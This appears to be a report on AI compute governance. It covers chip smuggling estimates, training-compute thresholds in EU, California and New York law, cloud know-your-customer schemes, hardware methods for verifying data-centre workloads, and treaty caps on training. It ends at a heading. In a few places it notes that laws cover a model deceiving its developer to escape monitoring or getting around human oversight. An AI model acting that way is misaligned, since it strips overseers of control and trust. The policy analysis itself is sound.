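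Some supporters of tracking think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, complains that the deadlines are longer than those in the 2025 version and that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on short notice. The word "periodic" matters most if the Commerce Department chooses audits over pings.

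A one-year deadline may be reasonable. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* defines "near-term" as about one year. But more chips could be smuggled into China during that time. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100e, or about 40,000 a month. If smuggling continued at that pace, a system that stopped only a quarter of it would keep about 10,000 H100e a month out of China. The pace may have slowed, since investigators have disrupted several large operations. The Commerce Department could also require checks before the bill's deadline, starting with chips that Nvidia's tool already covers.

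## Laws that apply above a set amount of computing

Export licences and location checks apply to chips. Other laws apply to the companies that train AI models, and several of them use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra legal duties begin. Lawmakers care about how dangerous a model might be, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. They use computation instead because a developer has to plan it in advance.

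### Calculating training compute

The usual method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. An H100's rated speed is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and 90 days is about 7.78 million seconds. The total is

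100,000 × (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

This run would pass the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about three days, and California and New York's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days.

An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates can easily misestimate the amount of computing used. Utilisation of 30 per cent would give 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and 50 per cent would give 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. An H100 is also twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so guessing the wrong format can double or halve the estimate.

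The developer can check the total another way. For the most common kind of language model, training takes about 6 FLOP for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

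A threshold can also be converted into money. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that run costs $14 million, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs $140 million. Neither figure includes salaries, experiments or failed runs.

### The rules and their status

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
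|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or a cluster above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | Report training plans, test results and large clusters to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
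| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours and a filing with the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

President Biden issued the executive order in October 2023. Its rule on clusters covered any that exceeded 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That speed equals about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rating. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. Ansari argues that the order showed this kind of reporting was workable to administer, but it lasted less than 15 months and nobody tested whether the reports were accurate or complete.

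The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", according to a copy of the European Commission's guidelines published by PPC Land (2025). The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to cross it (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). They can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

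These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That may be enough to supervise a handful of companies, but probably not to examine dozens of models in depth.

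AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act's text in a database of AI laws, sets out two tiers of duties. The act, which also protects some AI whistleblowers, defines a "frontier developer" as any developer that starts training a model it intends to take past 10<sup>26</sup> operations. When a frontier developer releases the model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, which mostly involve death, injury, enormous damage, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

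A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, has heavier duties. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

New York copied most of this text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November,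 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of the three requires developers to get permission before training a model, although New York requires large developers to register.

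Congress could still override state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address catastrophic risks and bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development.

### Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies

Cloud companies could help regulators find out who is approaching a threshold. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme modelled on the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. Each cloud company would identify its largest customers and their owners. Ansari explains that the company would also add up the chip-hours each customer uses and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

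Chip-hours are an imperfect measure of computing, because the cloud company may not know how efficiently the customer uses the chips. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation but only 28 million at full speed. A cautious scheme would have to set the threshold at 28 million chip-hours, which would flag many customers well below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

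A customer could also divide its work among several cloud companies, and only a shared register would reveal the total. The scheme would miss companies that train on their own chips, as Google mostly does. It would cover OpenAI and Anthropic well because they rent most of their computing power.

The United States came closest to adopting such rules under Biden. The 2023 order required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. The nearest equivalent now is probably the November 2026 export rule on renting compute to Chinese companies. It gives data centre operators a strong reason to identify their customers, but it is meant to limit China's access to chips, not to find dangerous training runs.

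### The case for a compute threshold

Regulators can apply a compute threshold at little cost, and without burdening most developers, because few companies can afford to cross it. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that each does so only once or twice a year. A developer also knows before training whether it will cross the threshold, so a government can require a risk assessment before the run begins.

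The disadvantage is that a threshold divides developers into two groups, while most risks vary continuously. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, makes this point and describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. A poor threshold covers harmless models and misses dangerous ones.

### Better algorithms

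The first kind of error is already visible in Europe. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected in April that tens of models would pass that threshold in the coming months. Experts and European governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

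The second kind of error comes from better training methods, which reduce the computation needed for a given ability. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the requirement had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today could be matched in three years with

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 2<sup>36/8</sup> ≈ 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,

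which is below even the European threshold. Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, support compute thresholds but concede that such progress would soon make any fixed number outdated.

Raising the threshold would deal with the first problem but make the second worse. Pilz, Heim and Brown offer a useful way to think about this choice in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They point out that better efficiency gives more people access to existing abilities and also lets the developers with the most compute reach new ones first.

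Suppose one developer can use 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train a model and another can use 10<sup>25</sup>, and that a dangerous ability takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to produce. Only the larger developer can produce it. If better methods then cut the requirement a hundredfold, the smaller developer can produce it too. But the larger one can use the same methods to train a model that would previously have needed 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, and may discover abilities that nobody has seen before.

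A threshold that rises with the frontier is therefore a good way to find new dangers early. Regulators can watch a few large developers and prepare defences before others catch up. But such a threshold does little to contain a danger once the methods have spread. If an ability is so harmful that no careless developer should have it, the threshold would have to fall over time, and the law would cover more and more companies.

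How much time regulators get is uncertain. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it takes about four and a half years to fall a hundredfold. Smaller developers can also catch up by buying more chips or copying others' work, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best public closed ones. The argument also assumes that large developers learn about better methods at least as quickly as small ones. A small developer that kept a much better method secret could reach a new ability first while staying under the threshold.

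The Commission can change the European threshold without a new act of parliament. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and reviewing it regularly. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that this could require another law.

### Distillation and longer reasoning

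A developer can also produce a capable model without much training computation by distilling a stronger "teacher" model. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a clause covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, but the final definition of a frontier model has no such clause.

California and New York count the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other changes a developer makes to an earlier model toward their thresholds. This is important because developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, to teach models to reason at length. But a distilled model may be a new model trained from scratch, and the plain wording of either law does not seem to count the computing used to train its teacher model.

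It helps that someone must first train the teacher, and the laws will normally cover that developer. Distillation therefore spreads existing abilities more than it creates new ones. The teacher's developer can also try to detect customers who collect answers on a large scale. However, the safety duties do not pass to whoever trains the copy, even if the copy lacks the teacher's safeguards.

Computation at run time raises a different problem. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, or if many copies work together, and neither adds anything to its training total. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model with 400 billion weights, and each writes a million tokens a day. Together they use

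2 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> = 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day,

and would pass 10<sup>25</sup> in less than two weeks. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that all of them base their duties on training compute and none on inference. It concludes that thresholds are still useful for picking out models that may be highly capable, but are not a way to govern what happens after training.

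Once a large developer crosses California's threshold, its safety framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers internal use. *Beyond Training* describes exceptions for it, while Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. The answer matters a great deal if developers don't release their strongest models.

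A training threshold still misses a company that never crosses it but runs a fairly capable model on an enormous scale. A threshold for inference could cover such a company, but it would also cover ordinary businesses with popular products, because a billion harmless conversations can use as much computation as a large team of research agents.

### Many sites and unchecked figures

Training usually takes place in one large cluster because the chips exchange results constantly. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer before combining their results, so slower connections between distant sites are enough. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers might use such methods to avoid rules that assume frontier training needs a large, visible data centre.

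Whether a developer could avoid a law by splitting its computing across sites depends on what the law counts. Ten sites with 20,000 H100s each would all have been well below the limit of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in Biden's order, though together they would have reached almost twice that figure. Splitting the work does not avoid a threshold for the model's total training compute, because the total is the same wherever the chips are. A developer that used ten sites would still have to comply with the EU and California laws, although a violation would be harder to detect.

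Rahman recommends that owners register clusters above a certain speed or amount of memory, and that governments also rely on chip tracking, financial investigation and whistleblowers. A low registration limit would force anyone evading the law to use many small sites. Each site would need equipment, electricity and staff, so using more sites would make it more likely that someone notices or talks. But a low limit would require many universities and ordinary businesses to register.

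Large developers have less reason to hide training runs than this discussion may suggest, because they want to sell their models and a transparency law burdens them much less than a slower training run would. Secret training is a more serious worry under laws that forbid certain runs.

For now, regulators largely have to trust what developers tell them. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer used or whether it disclosed every run. California and New York do not require developers to disclose the total compute used in training, although New York's regulator can ask for more information.

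Outside estimates can rule out some training runs. Even at its full 8-bit speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100s performs only about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year, so a developer with no other chips could not have carried out a run of 10<sup>26</sup> in that time. But the estimates cannot show that a large run took place, because an owner of 100,000 chips may have used them for one huge model or a hundred small ones. An inspector would need evidence from inside the data centre to tell which.

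### Spending, revenue and tested ability

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act based partly on what developers spent on compute, with a minimum of $100 million for a frontier model. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the final version replaced the spending test with a revenue threshold of $500 million but kept the compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

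Revenue is easy to check from company accounts, and a company with large sales can afford to comply. But revenue measures commercial success rather than danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product could train one of the world's most capable models while earning almost nothing. In California it would still have the basic duties of a frontier developer but would not have to publish a safety framework.

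In late October 2026, two New York legislators proposed a bill to close this gap. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years developing frontier models. These companies would also have to report quarterly on how much of their AI research they have automated, and undergo assessments by state-licensed examiners.

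A spending threshold has the advantage of adjusting as computing gets cheaper, because the same sum buys more computation each year. It can also include experiments and other research outside the final training run. Its weakness is that spending is hard to measure consistently. A company that develops its own chips may report a much lower cost than one that rents them, and a cloud company that invests in a developer may pay partly in computing credits that are hard to value.

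Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. A small model that can help someone design a biological weapon deserves attention however little it cost. But testers need a finished or partly trained model, so their results come too late to decide who must take precautions before training. Tests can also miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. If a law covered developers based only on their models' abilities, every developer would have to test its models to find out whether it was covered, which would remove much of the relief that thresholds give small companies.

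In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal safety bill that he attributed to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Sacks has a point about the threshold, since a well-funded start-up could pay for the $14 million run needed to reach it. The harm to such companies would depend on what the law required of them. Publishing a model's release date and intended uses costs almost nothing, but outside audits could be expensive.

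The best arrangement probably uses compute to decide which models to examine first and tests to decide how strictly to regulate them. The EU's law comes closest, because developers above the threshold can present evidence that their model is not dangerous, and the Commission can add capable models that fall below the threshold. The EU's approach only works if the Commission has enough staff to judge the evidence. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the state's definitions by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

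## Checking what a large cluster is used for

An inspector at a data centre would need to find out how many AI chips it contains, what those chips are doing, and whether this matches what the operator declared. Satellite images can help only with the first question.

Even perfect monitoring of a declared site cannot reveal chips kept elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on declared sites than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They consider satellite searches reliable only for sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s.

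### How ready the methods are

In April 2026 Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcing rules. The ratings run from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". Near-term methods need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that require R&D are plausible but have no working prototype. Six of the methods bear most directly on counting chips and checking their use:

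| Method | What it measures | Who must cooperate | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and network records | Chips rented, hours, power, data traffic | Cloud company | Deployable now |
| Workload classification | Patterns in power, memory use and similar signals | Operator of the chips | Deployable now if the operator is honest, otherwise near-term |
| Facility power | Electricity use of the whole site | Site owner | Deployable now for rough checks, near-term for identifying AI |
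| Chip registry | Identity, owner and location of each chip | Chip makers, sellers and owners | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Operations each chip performs | Chip designers | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | Data and instructions entering and leaving a chip | Chip designers or makers of add-on parts, and owners | Requires R&D |

The ratings are Ansari's own judgements from published work, and several relevant experiments have appeared since.

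### Billing and network records

An inspector can use a cloud company's records to distinguish a customer who runs 20,000 linked chips for three months from thousands of customers who rent eight each, but must trust the company to hand over complete records. Avellar classifies audits of the capacity cloud companies supply to customers as novel and relatively invasive.

If a cluster is not run by a trustworthy cloud company, inspectors could record the data that enters and leaves it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture this traffic in a way both the operator and the inspectors could trust. The design is schematic, and inspectors would still have to check the recordings against the operator's declaration.

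### Recognising training from a chip's own readings

Training has a physical signature because it involves more steps than inference. During training, after the model produces an output, the computer works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running inference on it.

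Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether Nvidia's built-in readings are enough to distinguish training from other work. They recorded nine signals every second, including power, temperature and memory use, across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours in all. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific computing. A classifier that combined 400 decision trees correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of 30-second windows as training or not training.

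The classifier recognised 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged about 3.1 per cent of the others. The false alarms would matter at a site where training was rare. If 100 of 10,000 windows contained training, the classifier would flag about 99 of them and about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be false. A long training run would produce many alarms in a row, which would help inspectors distinguish it from scattered errors.

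The larger weakness is that software under the operator's control collects the readings. The operator could send inspectors false readings, and no classifier could correct for that. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their result depends on tamper-resistant hardware that does not yet exist.

### Sensors that belong to the inspector

An inspector can avoid this problem by clamping a sensor around a chip's power cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

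These classifiers learn from examples of prohibited work, so they may fail on new kinds of prohibited work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead fitted a detector only to the work the operator had declared, which was inference and idling. The detector flags anything that looks different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200, and the detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training.

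That figure comes mostly from data recorded while Kimpson was developing the method. In a separate day's recordings, the detector caught all 188 usable episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate under a normal customer load is practically unknown.

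The detector depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the detector treated nearly all idle time as suspicious, a mistake that inspectors would notice. A corrupted recording is worse, because it can make the detector miss training without raising any alarm. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording, spread it over several sessions and regularly test the detector on known training runs.

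An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. In the experiment, ordinary non-AI computing set it off almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which is a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation.

The tests were on a far smaller scale than a real data centre. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 has about 2,400 times as many. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine, whereas Colossus 2 had an estimated 440,000 processors by June 2026. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 had its own sensor, and each sensor raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to look for patterns across many chips, and nobody has yet tested how well that works.

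### What a power meter can show

A single meter on the main supply would be much cheaper than a sensor on every chip. During large training runs, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this cycle as its timing drifts. The method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

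A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an inspector who judged each one separately would get about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Combining a whole day's readings reduces false alarms. But other equipment with a similar rhythm could also trigger the detector, and all the readings came from a computer simulation.

The studies of telemetry, cable sensors and facility meters also tested deliberate disguise, which sometimes worked but often made training slower or more expensive.

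Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computation took place. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, so the same electricity can pay for very different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, express the uncertainty as

β = most hidden computation the readings cannot rule out ÷ full capacity of the machine in the declared format.

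On Nvidia A100s, inspectors who had only the power readings and a check on the declared number format could not rule out a whole machine's worth of undeclared work (β = 1.16). β can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format than the declared one.

Inspectors could reduce β to about 0.34 by repeating the declared work on their own chips, but they would also need to know the clock speed of the operator's chips, and nobody has a deployable way to check that. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power bring β down to 0.059. If that figure held for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the unexplained capacity would equal 5,900 chips. At their rated 16-bit speed, these could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in

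10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (5,900 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 17 million seconds,

or about 200 days. Even on the most favourable assumptions, a power meter alone could therefore miss a run large enough to cross California's threshold.

### Chip registries

A registry would give every advanced chip an identity and record its owner and location from factory to scrapyard. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one. Inspectors would not have to examine every chip to check an owner's entries. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing, a random check of n chips finds at least one gap with probability

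1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

If 1 per cent of the registered chips at a site would fail inspection, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. Remote location checks could supplement these visits. Neither method would find chips that were never registered, including many of those sold before the registry began.

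### Meters inside the chip

An on-chip meter would count a chip's operations directly. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat. A more secure design by James Petrie would spread 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects the blocks would need to be larger to resist physical attacks.

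*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a separate "guarantee processor" between the chip and everything else, an arrangement it calls a flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround the chip and the guarantee processor and erase their secret keys if anyone tried to break in. The guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records and certify that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or the developer's methods.

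*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes several ways to add usage checks to AI hardware. A processor built into the AI chip would be the most secure, but it needs the chip designer's help and cannot be added to existing chips. Other companies might be able to supply a modified network card that does the same job, although an attacker could separate it from the chip more easily. Changing the firmware, the basic code that runs a device, would be quicker but usually requires the manufacturer's digital signature. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but this now looks very unlikely because Ansari still found no working prototype of on-chip metering in April 2026.

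A guarantee processor also cannot detect how people use the results. A model that searches a program for security flaws may perform the same computation whether its user wants to fix them or exploit them.

### The methods treaties need most

A national regulator can start with cloud records, because it has legal power over the companies that keep them. Rival states that sign a treaty have much less reason to trust each other's companies. Ansari finds that these states would benefit most from on-chip metering, guarantee processors, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches, all of which still require R&D.

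Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new hardware would then take about four more years to spread through the installed stock. Work that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to remain concentrated enough for governments to impose such hardware only until sometime between 2032 and 2036, so even an immediate start might be too late.

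Petrie and Aarne give a somewhat shorter estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years, because they estimate only when equipped chips would displace older ones at the frontier. If the world's stock of computing power kept tripling each year and every new chip had the device, unequipped chips would fall to a ninth of total capacity in two years. But those chips would still exist, and the stock at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Half a per cent of that could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a month.

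Physical inspections are an exception to the mismatch because Ansari rates them both deployable now and well suited to treaties. External sensors could also avoid much of the delay because inspectors can fit them to existing cables. The most promising early system would probably combine a registry, inspections and external sensors, with inspectors rerunning samples of the declared work. It would still give only a rough limit on the total amount of computation.

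### Secrets, security and off-switches

Nvidia's once-a-second readings contain no weights, training data or code. Faster measurements can reveal more than an operator wants to share. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered a neural network's design and weights from physical signals. Their detector lost little accuracy when they kept only one sample in 256, so an agreement could limit how often inspectors take measurements. That still leaves about 39,000 samples a second, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not test what measurements at that rate would reveal.

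A guarantee processor would have access to far more, including any weights that leave the chip, so a hidden backdoor in it would be very useful to spies. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, the factories to be under international supervision, and experts to take sample devices apart to check that they match the design.

Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering with a chip to leave evidence, because a state might break into a few chips but breaking into thousands would be too expensive. A backdoor inserted during manufacturing is more worrying because it could affect every device.

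The most dangerous feature is a remote off-switch. A chip might stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. Regulators could then halt a forbidden training run, but whoever issued the licences could also shut down a rival country's data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but cannot shut down reactors remotely. The United States dominates chip design, so other governments have good reason to fear that it would control the switch.

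Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their design has significant potential for abuse. They argue that a version without enforcement would give states no new coercive power. But the design accepts firmware updates, and whoever approves them could later add an off-switch. Hardware with no means of stopping the chip would be a stronger safeguard, though inspectors could then only report a violation.

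They also suggest requiring several governments to approve any change to the rules. This would make abuse harder, but the voting rule matters a great deal. If five governments must all agree to renew a licence, any one of them can shut down the chips by refusing, while if all five must agree to revoke it, any one can protect a violator.

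## Proposals to cap, slow, pool or spread computing power

Governments with registries, inspections and sensors would still have to decide what to use them for. Most proposals for the world's large holdings of AI chips would cap the computation anyone may use for training, slow down the companies at the frontier, pool their chips in a single project, or spread computing power among more people.

| Proposal | What happens to large holdings of chips | Who decides | What someone must measure |
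|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Owners keep them, under inspection | The United States and China, in a joint council | Every sizeable cluster and every large training run |
| Slow | Companies keep them but use them less, or later, to improve AI | A national regulator | What each new model can do, and how a company divides its compute |
| Pool | One project takes them over | The governments that sponsor it | Members' contributions, and chips outside the project |
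| Spread | Universities, public bodies and smaller companies get a share | Science funders and competition authorities | Who has access, and on what terms |

### A treaty that caps training

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley that expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these limits:

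| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No oversight |
| Training a new model | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing |
| Training a new model | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
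| Owning a cluster | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Must be in a declared, monitored site within 120 days |
| Moving AI chips | Any planned transfer | 14 days' notice and prior approval |

People could keep using existing models, and large data centres could stay in place under private ownership. The ban on training would start at a tenth of the computing power that triggers the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used about 38 times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they expect better methods to make each permitted run more productive by the time a treaty takes effect.

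The limit on clusters follows from the limits on training. If 16 H100s run at half their 8-bit speed, they reach the monitored level in

10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week, and the banned level in two years. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

A larger hidden cluster is a harder problem, because 1,000 undeclared H100s running at the same speed would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 chips have already been smuggled into China. One breach with 1,000 chips would probably not be a catastrophe, because they would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It would be more serious if better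 methods let a small cluster do the work of a large one.

For this reason the draft also restricts research. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, roughly threefold a year, a job that now needs 16 H100s would need 0.6 of one after three years, and inspectors would have to monitor individual chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a later paper from the same institute, gives estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the same change would take less than ten months. The treaty would ban work on more capable general models, and inspectors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do it. Barnett points out that the restrictions would fail if researchers moved to countries outside the treaty, or if AI could do the research itself.

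The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. The head of that body could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Each country's inspectors could also block the other's medium-sized training runs. That could lead to tit-for-tat refusals, though each side would know the other could retaliate.

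The most serious objection is that a state might sign the treaty, hide some chips and overtake everyone who complied. Ansari found that the hardware best suited to catching such cheating does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors could start with continuous physical access to declared sites, supported by intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Treaty members could impose sanctions on a violator and, as a last resort, disrupt its project. This answer is reasonable for large sites but weaker for a few thousand chips in a military base. The bigger obstacle for now is political. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggest building up to the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency.

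### Slowing the frontier developers

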